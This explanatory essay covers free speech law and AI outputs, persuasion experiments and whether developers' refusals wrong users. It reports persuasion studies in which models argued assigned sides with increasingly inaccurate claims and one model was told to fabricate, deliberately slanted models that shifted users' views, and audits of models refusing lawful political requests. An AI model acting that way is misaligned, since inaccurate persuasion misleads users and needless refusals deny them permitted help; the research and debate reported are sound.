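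Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, relies on the right that the Court recognised in *Mandel* and gives less weight to the professors' defeat. He imagines a law that says "No bot may speak ill of the president", and he calls "abhorrent" the conclusion that the state may regulate a bot however it likes because the bot has no rights. That conclusion would let a democracy adopt rules like those China's internet regulator drafted in April 2023, which forbade negative statements about the country's leaders. He takes *Mandel* to mean that any restriction on speech, even the speech of an entity without constitutional rights, needs an adequate justification if people say they want to hear it. He argues that the professors lost because the power to exclude foreigners is exceptional and because the Court had not yet developed its modern rule against viewpoint discrimination.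 The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Kleindienst v. Mandel* also traces the result to Congress's power over immigration, which the Court had upheld in the Chinese Exclusion Case.

Salib thinks the professors lost because they were only listeners. He compares their case with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government tried to deport another foreigner who published communist literature. Bridges, a union organiser, already lived in the United States and therefore had speech rights, and the Court would not let the government deport him without proof that he advocated violent overthrow. Outside immigration, Salib cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court upheld a California rule that let prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. A "substantial" justification was enough. He concludes that the state may regulate AI outputs whenever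 it has a genuine and legitimate reason, a far easier test to meet than the one American courts normally apply to laws about the content of speech.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is awkward for Salib, as *Bridges* is for Sunstein. Congress had allowed the government to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court struck the law down, although the foreign senders had no more rights than Mandel. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, this was the first time the Court had struck down an act of Congress on First Amendment grounds, and the decision established the public's right to receive ideas from abroad. Salib replies that the case was really about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. But the *Mandel* opinion, seven years later, describes the law as a burden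 on the addressee's First Amendment right. *Lamont* is also a closer analogy to a law about chatbots than the cases about visas and prison interviews are, since the state was keeping a text from a reader at home because of the opinions in it.

Even under Salib's test, a court would probably strike down a ban on criticising the president, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for one. He and Sunstein disagree more about laws with a legitimate purpose, such as the broad safety rules that Salib wants legislators to be free to write. American courts have not chosen between their views. Sunstein calls it "an unanswered question" whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI system.

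### Article 10 and the blocking of YouTube

American judges had to infer the right to receive ideas, but the European Convention on Human Rights states it outright. Article 10 protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority".

Bassini (2025) argues in *Speech without a Speaker* that the reader's right to receive information under Article 10 is the best basis for covering AI output in Europe. The article gives its rights to "everyone". The European Court of Human Rights has extended that word to companies, but it would be a stretch to include an AI system, partly because anyone who brings a case must be the victim of a violation. A reader can meet that condition. In *Cengiz v Turkey* (2015), Turkey had blocked all of YouTube to prevent access to ten web pages. The order did not target the law professors who complained about it, but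 the Court accepted them as victims and found that Turkey had breached Article 10. In other cases the Court has applied the right to cultural expression and, under certain conditions, to pure entertainment.

*Cengiz* doesn't settle the question for AI, because people made the videos on YouTube and the professors also wanted to share information there. Bassini argues from distrust of government, which he thinks applies whether the source is human or artificial. A ministry that wants to suppress an argument has the same motive whether a person or a machine wrote it. Bassini finds no reason in American or European law to exclude AI content from free speech coverage. A state could still prohibit defamatory outputs or ban language models from school exams, but it would have to justify each restriction under the tests that apply to other limits on expression.

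European law also requires more of the state. In cases about public broadcasting, the Court has said that states must give the public access to "impartial and accurate information" and a range of opinion. The German and Italian constitutional courts have relied on the interests of audiences in their rulings on broadcasting and media pluralism. It is less clear whether people have a right to information of a certain quality, or a right not to be disinformed. In a 1979 case about the *Sunday Times*, the Court spoke of the public's right to be "properly informed", but, as Bassini notes, it dropped the word "properly" in later cases.

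### One right, two opposite laws

In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Étienne Brown imagines two governments that regulate chatbots. One has a law on weapons, conspiracy theories and self-harm, which he calls AI Safety, and the other has a law on diverse viewpoints, which he calls Political Bias. Both laws keep a chatbot off the market if it fails the test, so a lot can depend on a word like "properly". Under Political Bias, the developer has to prove that its chatbot passes.

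Brown draws on the philosopher Rubén Marciel, whose *On citizens' right to information* (2023) identifies two interests behind that right. A citizen needs to be well informed so that she can competently advance her own political views, and she needs her fellow citizens to be well informed so that they don't support harmful or unjust policies. The second interest is important here because it gives her a stake in what other people read.

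Marciel describes a moral right of citizens to be offered the information they need for politics, which may differ from what they are curious about. He deliberately leaves open what the state must do to fulfil this right. On a laissez-faire reading, the state should mostly not intervene, because competing private media inform people better than officials would. On a more demanding reading, it must act, for instance by creating good public media, supporting non-profit outlets or making private media present different views fairly. Brown supports the demanding reading by quoting Jürgen Habermas's point that the freedom to publish a newspaper does not by itself guarantee an informed public.

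A woman whose brother believes the last election was stolen might ask a chatbot to set out the theory as its believers would, so that she can argue with him. If the state's only duty is not to interfere, AI Safety wrongs her by withholding something she is looking for and leaving her worse prepared for a political argument. If the state must also secure good information, her interest in what other people believe counts in favour of the law. She may not want a million other voters to hear the same theory from a patient, fluent chatbot, and in that case the state may owe her some protection against it.

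The two readings differ on Political Bias in the same way. On the laissez-faire reading, it is a serious violation because a developer that can't prove its chatbot unbiased must withdraw the whole product, including the answers nobody objected to. On the demanding reading, it serves both of Marciel's interests, because the user hears objections to her own opinions and the people who might outvote her hear objections to theirs.

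So, as Brown observes, the right that people would invoke against regulation might require it. The American precedents contain the same tension. To support the right to receive ideas, the *Mandel* Court cited, among other decisions, *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). In *Red Lion*, the Court had used the public's right to *uphold* the fairness doctrine, a rule that made broadcasters cover public issues and give time to opposing views.

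Some of the conflict is only apparent. Marciel's right covers information useful for politics, so however it is read, it has little bearing on weapon instructions or encouragement of self-harm. The broader right in Article 10 might cover such answers, but the state can then appeal to safety, which Brown accepts may justify a restriction. The state could also meet a duty to secure good information by adding sources, such as a public broadcaster or a better library, rather than by regulating what chatbots may say. Someone who accepts the duty but distrusts officials has good reason to prefer this, because a bad public broadcaster leaves other sources in place, while a bad licensing rule removes them.

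### Toys, false advertisements and willing speakers

If a reader's interest is enough for coverage, it is hard to say what would not be covered. Thermometers inform people, yet nobody thinks accuracy standards for them raise a free speech question. Sunstein imagines a law about the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that answers questions with stock phrases such as "Most likely". The law would require the toy to answer yes whenever someone asks whether the president has made the right decision, and Sunstein accepts that, by his argument, it would be unconstitutional.

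This is less absurd than it sounds, because legislators would be using a trivial toy to spread approval of the president. The best reply to the objection is therefore to look at the state's purpose. An accuracy standard for thermometers has nothing to do with controlling opinion, but a government would be trying to control opinion if it ordered public thermometers to stop at 35 degrees in a heatwave to spare itself embarrassment. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, whom Bassini quotes, recommend asking whether the government means to target speech, instead of whether an activity is speech. They concede that this approach doesn't tell governments when they may regulate.

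Sunstein applies existing American law to several possible rules. A university may ban chatbots from exams, and a legislature may require them to comply with privacy law, because neither rule depends on which opinions the answers express. A law that let people use AI only in petrol stations would also be neutral between opinions, but it would be invalid because it serves no serious purpose. A ban on discussing foreign policy would be presumptively invalid, even if it treated all opinions on foreign policy alike. The listener-based argument therefore covers a great many devices but still allows most ordinary regulation of them.

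False answers are a harder problem, because they don't inform anyone. In April 2023 Sunstein asked ChatGPT to write a false advertisement saying that aspirin prevents cancer, and it did. A reader who believed the advertisement would be worse off, so her interest in being informed would count against a right to receive it. That interest would also count against a right to receive output designed to bypass her judgement, regardless of how often AI answers persuade people.

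One reply is that the law already deals with some falsehoods. False commercial advertising and libel are unprotected when people produce them, and Sunstein says the same is true when AI does. For other falsehoods, TechFreedom's Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, appeals to people's right to encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, he adds that the case for restriction depends on the assumption that citizens can't be trusted to think. Mill's argument from fallibility is stronger because it doesn't require a flattering view of citizens. People can also have good uses for a false text, as Sunstein did when he reprinted his advertisement in a law review.

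That reply works well for disputed claims about politics or history, but less well for claims the user cannot test. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a medicine and gets the wrong number relies on the answer without weighing it. The listener-based argument protects answers for her sake, so it is a poor defence against a law that helps her. A company could avoid this weakness by claiming the answer as its own speech.

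American advertising law gives the concession some support. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, as AEI explains, the Supreme Court protected information about prescription drug prices because the public had a right to know accurate prices. False or misleading advertising gets less protection. But Volokh warns against generalising from this, because he attributes the weaker protection to other features of advertising and not to the fact that its protection is based on listeners' interests.

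Another objection is that in most of the cases about listeners, a speaker was trying to reach them. Mandel wanted to come to America, and the senders in *Lamont* had mailed their pamphlets. On this view, a right to receive comes only from somebody's right to send. A dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Ed. v. Pico*, a 1982 case about books in school libraries, objected to a "previously unheard of" right of access to particular books, which supposedly followed from the sender's right.

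In Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, the historian Anne Twitty points out that opponents of slavery defended the public's right to hear and circulate contested ideas as well as the right to speak. She says scholars might draw on that tradition to argue for protecting AI output. The constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis objects that the First Amendment exists for human expression and self-government.

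But readers are the ones who govern themselves. A voter who works through an AI-composed argument before a referendum is doing what Meiklejohn wanted citizens to do, whether or not anyone meant the argument. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, reasoned that the First Amendment protects the freedom to hear because it protects a process of public reasoning. People can use material in that process even if nobody intended it as a contribution.

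The requirement of a willing speaker is sensible because it prevents a right to listen from becoming a right to make someone talk. An answer system already on the market doesn't raise that problem, because the developer offers it, the user asks her question, and only the state objects. A willing supplier is enough for this purpose. A bookshop that stocks Machiavelli is in much the same position, since the author is dead but the shop is willing to sell his book.

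Salib accepts that a right to receive information can exist without an identifiable speaker, but he finds its legal protection even weaker. Citing *Pico*, he notes that courts often let the state discriminate by viewpoint in such cases, as long as it does not do so in a "narrowly partisan or political" way. That standard comes from a dispute about school libraries, where the state supplies the books and has to choose among them, so it is a doubtful guide to a law that stops a private company from answering adults.

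### Blocking an answer and owing one

When an AI system doesn't give a user the case for voter tests, whether her rights are at issue depends heavily on the reason. If the state has banned such answers, she can complain that the state came between her and a system that would have replied. If the developer has set its system to decline, the state has blocked nothing, and to have a complaint she must show that some specific party owed her the answer.

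Marciel's own account shows that such a claim is hard to turn into law. He assigns journalists moral duties, and he gives the state a duty to foster good journalism, not to guarantee any particular citizen a particular article. In *A right to the news?* (2025), he considers the objection that a right to quality news would in effect abolish journalists' freedom. He thinks the objection succeeds only against an individual legal right. He argues that a moral right to quality news is compatible with journalistic freedom and can still have legal effects.

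An individual legal right to answers would create the same difficulty for answer systems, because judges would have to decide what each system should have said. A developer might still have a moral duty to answer, but that duty would depend on the developer's role and power, which the right against state interference does not cover.

In part, Brown's Political Bias law requires developers to supply viewpoints that their systems might otherwise leave out. A user who supports it can't rely on *Mandel* or *Cengiz*, where people asked only that the state stop blocking access to speech. *Red Lion* and the European broadcasting cases offer her some support, but they concerned broadcasters that the state already licensed or ran, and it does not license or run most answer systems.

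## How much do AI answers shape what people believe?

People who want to protect AI answers and people who fear slanted ones both assume that the answers affect what the public thinks. Surveys show how many people ask AI systems about public affairs, and experiments measure whether opinions change afterwards.

### How many people ask

About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026. About four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13% used them for news. These figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation.

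Many more people read AI answers in search engine summaries, without opening a chatbot. By December, 77% of US adults saw these summaries at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The summaries seem to replace some reading of other sites. People who saw a summary clicked on links less often than people who didn't (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*).

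Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, which gives the chatbots some influence over what else they believe. But not all users trust everything they read. In the US, 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026).

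Using chatbots directly for voting is less common. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. Of that group, 71% wanted to check something they had heard and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Those who wanted suggestions make up about 3% of all US adults.

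These numbers probably understate political use. Someone who asks whether rent control works is forming a political opinion, but may not describe that as getting news or researching an election. The pollster Verasight asked 1,000 Americans more broadly about informing themselves on politics, and 56% said they never used chatbots for it (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026). The other 44% may use them at least occasionally.

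### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

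Larger models persuaded better, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values.

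In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate overall. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue with information, its accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. This may be because a model pressed for more facts starts using less accurate ones. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate without making it significantly more convincing.

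Lin and colleagues ran a related experiment, published in *Nature*, before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model shifted by 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of campaign advertisements, according to Bailey and Torres (2025).

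A three-point shift on this scale does not mean a three-point swing in votes, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly still vote against her. The effects were larger on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject most voters had probably thought about less than Trump. Smithsonian Magazine reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points on that proposal.

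Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself adds to a model's persuasiveness. In the *Science* experiments, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that in the United States, neither interactive exchanges nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for tailored messages fits the small effect of personal information in the British experiments.

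The most demanding test so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and research them in advance. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

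Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims was strongly correlated with how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

This is a problem for anyone who expects readers to sort true from false unaided. It is less of a problem for Mill, who relied on opposing speakers to expose mistakes, because nobody in these conversations argued the other side. It also doesn't justify restricting persuasive answers, at least under Scanlon's 1972 principle, which makes no exception for arguments that AI presents unusually well.

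### Slanted help with an ordinary task

People usually go to AI systems for help with a task, not to have their opinions changed, but a slanted system can influence them while it helps. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested this by giving Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them which. In one experiment, participants formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics after discussing them with the model. In the other, they divided a city's budget among services such as education and public safety. The opinions and budget choices of people who used a slanted model tended to shift toward its slant, even when that slant opposed their own party.

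In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some with an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The posts written with that assistant leaned the same way, and so did their writers' answers to a survey afterwards. The evidence on such suggestions is mixed, however, and *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* notes that some studies found no influence.

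In both experiments, the researchers built in the slant on purpose, and the systems people normally use may lean much less. In 2024, Potter and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions by having 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with standard models that were not told to persuade them. About a fifth of Trump's supporters backed him less strongly afterwards. Even in this study, the voters were discussing politics because the researchers had asked them to.

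These studies matter more for free speech than the debating contests do, because the user has less chance to guard against bias. Someone who asks for a neutral summary of a budget dispute may not think to allow for a slant, as a reader can with a columnist she knows is conservative.

### What survives outside the experiment

In most of these studies, researchers paid participants to have an assigned conversation, often with a model told to change their minds. Participants in the *Science* experiments could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, which suggests they found the conversation interesting. They had already signed up for a study, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that sustained conversations (a median of 14 minutes in their experiments) are hard to reproduce without paying people. Vargiu and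 Nai add that real campaigns surround voters with competing messages, and that people can ignore the ones they dislike.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September, five to ten months after the conversations, the 2026 researchers got new ratings from 2,782 of the participants who had discussed policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI had been far better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

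A shift of 1.9 points most of a year after one conversation is still surprising, since campaign messages usually have less effect. But the shift is small, and it came from a long exchange in which the model argued hard. A single ordinary answer that the user skims probably has much less effect on an opinion she already holds.

Daily use could also influence people more than the experiments did in some ways. People may use the same system for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* cites earlier research that found long exposure to slanted newspapers and television influences political decisions. Participants in Lin's study also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, whereas users who trust their usual chatbot get no such warning.

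AI answers can also influence beliefs for the better. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet did. If that holds in daily use, a ban on political answers would deprive users of a useful source of information, though they could find the information elsewhere with some effort.

The most likely danger is a small effect on a very large number of people. If slanted search summaries moved the average reader by half a point, no reader would notice, but the shift could still matter in a close election. These experiments make such an effect plausible enough that a developer can't dismiss a complaint about slant by saying that nobody takes the answers seriously, though they don't establish that the effect exists.

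### Do opinions become more alike?

Americans who use chatbots mostly use the same few. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini. Gottfried and colleagues found that about one in ten or fewer used Grok or Claude. If millions of people consult one system whose answers tend to favour certain arguments, their opinions could converge, even if none of those answers is false.

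In a 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average participant moved 9.4 points towards the AI model's side, but those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, which brought them closer to the people who already agreed. Part of the difference arises because people who already strongly agreed had little room to move further. The models also argued for only one side. A system that presented both sides might leave people as divided as before, or give them arguments they hadn't encountered.

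The evidence about what people write is more direct. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked people to write argumentative essays either alone or with help from one of two language models. Essays written with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, were more similar to one another than essays written alone. Essays written with the original GPT-3, which hadn't had that training, were not, so post-training may be a cause. But most of the similarity came from the text that InstructGPT contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves were about as varied as when they wrote alone.

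A small study of models that are now several generations old provides modest evidence that AI help can narrow the range of what people publish. It is much weaker evidence about what they believe, since a writer may accept a bland sentence to finish an essay without changing her mind. To show that reliance on a few systems narrows opinion, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and rule out that people who choose the same system already think alike.

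## Should free speech principles bind the companies that build these systems?

A ghostwriter who turns down a politician's memoir because she dislikes his politics has not violated his freedom of speech. He can write the book himself or hire somebody else. The same seems true of a company whose answer system declines to argue for voter tests. No government official has intervened, and people who run a business may ordinarily choose what they help to write.

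One moral reason for this default is that the people who build a system have convictions of their own, and the public blames them for what it produces. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025), the ethics adviser Tanya Goodin contrasts developers with social media platforms, which have for years denied responsibility for users' posts by saying they aren't publishers. Developers design the chatbot and choose its training data, so she thinks they must take responsibility for the results. If she is right, it is only fair to give them some control over those results.

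Critics of the default worry about private censorship, the suppression of lawful expression by a company or other non-state body. Most philosophers who write about it have social media in mind. They and human rights experts have argued that platforms owe users more than the default suggests because platforms control a public forum, hold great market power, have a responsibility to respect human rights, and have made public promises. Not all of these arguments apply to answer systems, because refusing an answer harms people differently from deleting a post.

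### What a refusal takes away

When Facebook deletes a post supporting voter tests, the author loses her readers. Brown argues that demotion, which leaves a post online but keeps it out of other users' feeds, also needs justification, because people mostly speak in order to reach somebody. If a chatbot declines to write the post, she can still write and publish it herself. Brown notes that philosophers usually treat free speech as a right against interference, which doesn't entitle a speaker to anyone's help.

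But a refusal can still deprive her of what she wanted if she asked only to understand the case for voter tests and had no plans to publish anything. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, told Index on Censorship that heavy restrictions on chatbots harm the diversity of perspectives people can obtain, even though each answer goes only to the person who asked.

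The other loss is help with expression. Suppose two neighbours want to write to the local paper about voter tests, and neither writes English confidently. The system polishes the letter against the tests but refuses to edit the letter in favour. Both neighbours can still send their letters, but only one letter will be polished. Chris Bousquet, whom Brown quotes, objects to viewpoint-based moderation on social media because it undermines people's equal opportunity for political influence. His objection fits this case well because the help is unequal. It would not apply to a system that refused to polish either letter, since that would not make the neighbours any less equal.

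"Censorship" is therefore a misleading word for most refusals, since the company has not stopped a speaker from reaching an audience. A refusal is more like a librarian declining to fetch a book than a police officer seizing it, though it can still be a serious failing.

### Does an answer system host a public forum?

In a passage that Brown quotes, the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have become public forums. He thinks their owners have no duty to keep them running, but must comply with the principle of free expression for as long as they do. In his view, any restriction that departs from the neutrality that principle requires is morally illegitimate.

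People in a forum address one another, but a user alone with a chatbot isn't addressing anyone else, so the developer has no rival speakers to treat neutrally. Kramer's standard would also be hard to meet. A platform can leave two opposed posts online without endorsing either, but an answer system has to generate every word of its reply, and almost any wording will favour some way of seeing the question.

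His argument still has some force for products that do stand between people. A search engine's composed summary affects whether readers reach the pages beneath it, so a publisher whose work the summary ignores has a complaint much like that of a user whose post a platform has demoted. A writing assistant inside an email program stands between the sender and the recipient. If it refused to handle a lawful message the sender had written herself, the company would be interfering with her speech in a fairly ordinary sense. When a system simply answers a user's question, however, developers need some other reason to be open.

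### A few models under many products

Market power is a better candidate for a reason to bind these companies, because it doesn't depend on users speaking to one another. Brown reports that Seth Lazar describes platforms' power over their users' speech as law-like. AI developers have less power than platforms over what people may say, but they may have a good deal of power over what people can easily find out.

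Switching products may not help a dissatisfied user. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, explains that the same model may run its developer's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool, a coding assistant and an independent developer's writing app. Firms that build on the model can add their own rules, but they may find it much harder to remove a restriction that the model's developer trained into it. As a result, their products can refuse requests because of a restriction they never chose.

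Defenders of the default argue that users can go to a competitor. Models do differ, and in one 2025 test the share of lawful but controversial requests they accepted ranged from about half to all. Competition helps most when a restriction is peculiar to one company, and less when all the companies have the same reason for caution, such as fear of bad press. It also works better against refusals than omissions, because a user who gets a fluent answer that omits the best argument has no reason to go elsewhere.

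Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, offer another way around a developer's restrictions, because other people can retrain them. But most users will never retrain a model, and open-weight models can be restrictive too. In 2025, The Future of Free Speech tested eight models, including open-weight ones from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Only the two Chinese models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, refused even to set out the arguments for a position, and all of those refusals concerned topics sensitive in China. Open weights mainly help start-ups and researchers, who can build a less restricted product that ordinary users might then choose.

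These replies show that a company's duty grows with its market power. A small firm that sells a chatbot to Catholic schools can steer its answers as it pleases, provided it tells the schools. A company whose model underlies a large share of other companies' products has less excuse for leaving out a lawful opinion, particularly if its rivals leave it out too. Reducing market power may be better than regulating its use. Brown suggests antitrust measures or public grants to create a variety of social media forums, without letting the state choose their algorithms. A government could similarly fund a variety of answer systems.

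### The responsibility to respect human rights

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which aren't legally binding, companies should avoid infringing human rights and address any harm to those rights in which they are involved. The Oversight Board applies two of the principles to model developers. Principle 19 extends a company's responsibility to harms directly linked to it through a business relationship, which for a developer includes harms caused by products its clients build on the model. Under Principle 23, a company should look for ways to honour international standards when local law conflicts with them.

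A company doesn't necessarily infringe people's right to receive information when its system withholds a lawful answer. A duty to respect a right is only a duty not to violate it, and the Guiding Principles don't explain why a developer would owe anyone the answer.

Free speech principles have much more force when a model's refusal extends a government's censorship. Suppose a country forbids criticism of its king, and a model declines to write a protest flyer about him for a user in Australia. The law violates the rights of people in that country, and the refusal extends its effect to someone the law doesn't bind. The Oversight Board tested for this pattern from Australia and found that models refused to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as freer ones. It couldn't establish why. The pattern might be deliberate, or it might come from the models' training data.

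The Board asks companies to look for such effects at every stage of development, which human rights lawyers call due diligence. It also asks them to publish how they respond to government demands, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has shaped an answer. Social media companies have had two decades to develop similar practices, such as sometimes blocking a post only in the country that objects to it so that everyone else can still read it. A developer can comply with all of this and still decline to write things for reasons of its own. Applied to answer systems, the Guiding Principles therefore serve mainly to limit censorship that originates outside the company and to encourage openness about it.

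### Holding companies to their word

The argument from public commitments transfers most easily to AI developers, because a promise doesn't depend on the technology involved. Jeffrey Howard and Sarah Fisher, whom Brown cites, suggest that a platform might acquire a duty to be a free speech zone by publicly committing to be one. Developers have made commitments too. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions" and the aim of letting users make their own best decisions. Five of the eight companies that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) audited for The Future of Free Speech had explicitly committed to free expression and a diversity of viewpoints: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

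A user who chose a product because of such a promise has a legitimate grievance if the system then refuses lawful political questions. But the company writes its own promises, usually in terms broad enough to fit many kinds of conduct, and it can change them. For example, the auditors' evidence that Anthropic had accepted international human rights law was a 2023 document that Anthropic has since replaced.

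Mistral AI scored zero for its commitment to free speech, yet its model was among the most willing to answer. If a company's duty came only from its promises, Mistral could start refusing questions without wronging anyone, while a company that had promised openness and mostly delivered it would be at fault for its lapses. Promises can add to a duty that comes from a company's power, and they give critics a standard the company can't easily reject, but they are a poor substitute for a reason that applies to every large developer.

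### Putting a misinformation rule to the test

Whatever the source of the duty, a company still needs a way to tell a justified restriction from an unjustified one. The best-developed test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Article 19 protects people's freedom to look for any kind of information or idea, to receive it and to pass it on. A state may restrict it only if the restriction passes each of these conditions:

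- *Legality.* A law sets out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
- *Legitimate aim.* The restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, the security of the nation, public order, health or morals.
- *Necessity and proportionality.* It is the least intrusive means of achieving that aim, and its cost to expression is in proportion to the interest it protects.

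Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied this test to eight companies' terms of service and usage policies, which they collected in May and June 2025. Take a typical rule from such a policy, that users must not generate misinformation. (Misinformation is false information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is the deliberate kind, and the auditors looked at rules on both.)

For a company, the auditors accept a detailed public policy in place of a law. They ask whether the policy defines misinformation and identifies the harm that justifies restricting it. Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek gave at least a broad definition, while OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba gave none. Anthropic's was the most detailed, covering, for example, deceptive claims about a person or an official procedure and false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. But a user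 who wanted an essay arguing that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory still couldn't tell from that definition whether she was allowed to ask for one. None of the seven companies identified a harm that explained its whole rule, so the auditors judged that all seven failed the test of legality. The eighth, xAI, had no misinformation rule and asked users only not to mislead people about the nature and source of the output.

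Stamping out falsehood is not in itself a legitimate aim. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, has said that states may not generally prohibit erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. A restriction must be closely connected to one of the listed aims, as a rule against false cancer cures is to public health. Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI mentioned health or elections, but only for part of what they restricted. The auditors accept that the companies may have had good aims in mind, but the policies didn't state them.

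To judge necessity, the auditors use three steps that David Kaye, a UN expert on free expression, recommended to internet companies. A company should consider tools that protect people without interfering with speech, choose the option that interferes least, and show that it works. An answer system has many alternatives to refusal. For example, it can write a requested essay and attach the best evidence against it, or answer a factual question and explain what remains in dispute.

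The auditors gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI credit for all three steps because the companies had discussed reducing refusals in technical reports and public statements. Meta, for example, reported that its refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2% between one model and the next. This credit is generous, because Kaye's last step requires that the remaining restrictions prevent harm, and the figure shows only that Meta was trying to refuse less.

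Proportionality also depends on how widely the content spreads. In an earlier audit of six chatbots, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) noted that spread is one of six factors in the UN's Rabat Plan of Action, a guide to when hateful speech amounts to criminal incitement. They thought spread was probably less of a concern for chatbots than for social media, since a post can reach thousands of people and a chatbot's reply reaches one. Yet the chatbot companies' hate speech policies seemed even stricter than those of the social media platforms. A popular system can still give the same false answer to a million people separately, which is a good reason to make its own answers accurate but a weaker reason to refuse one adult who knowingly asks for a one-sided essay.

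The 2025 auditors make a similar distinction. If a user asks whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, the company may have its system give the most reliable information or the range of views, and has no duty to promote a falsehood. If the user asks for a social media post arguing that it did, the company should be able to justify a refusal under Article 19.

A narrower rule could pass. For example, a company could publish a rule that its system will not help anyone give voters a false polling date, because people who believe it may lose their vote, and that the system will supply the correct date instead. Users can understand this rule, and it protects other people's rights without stopping anyone from making an argument. The company would struggle to write a comparable rule against essays in favour of voter tests.

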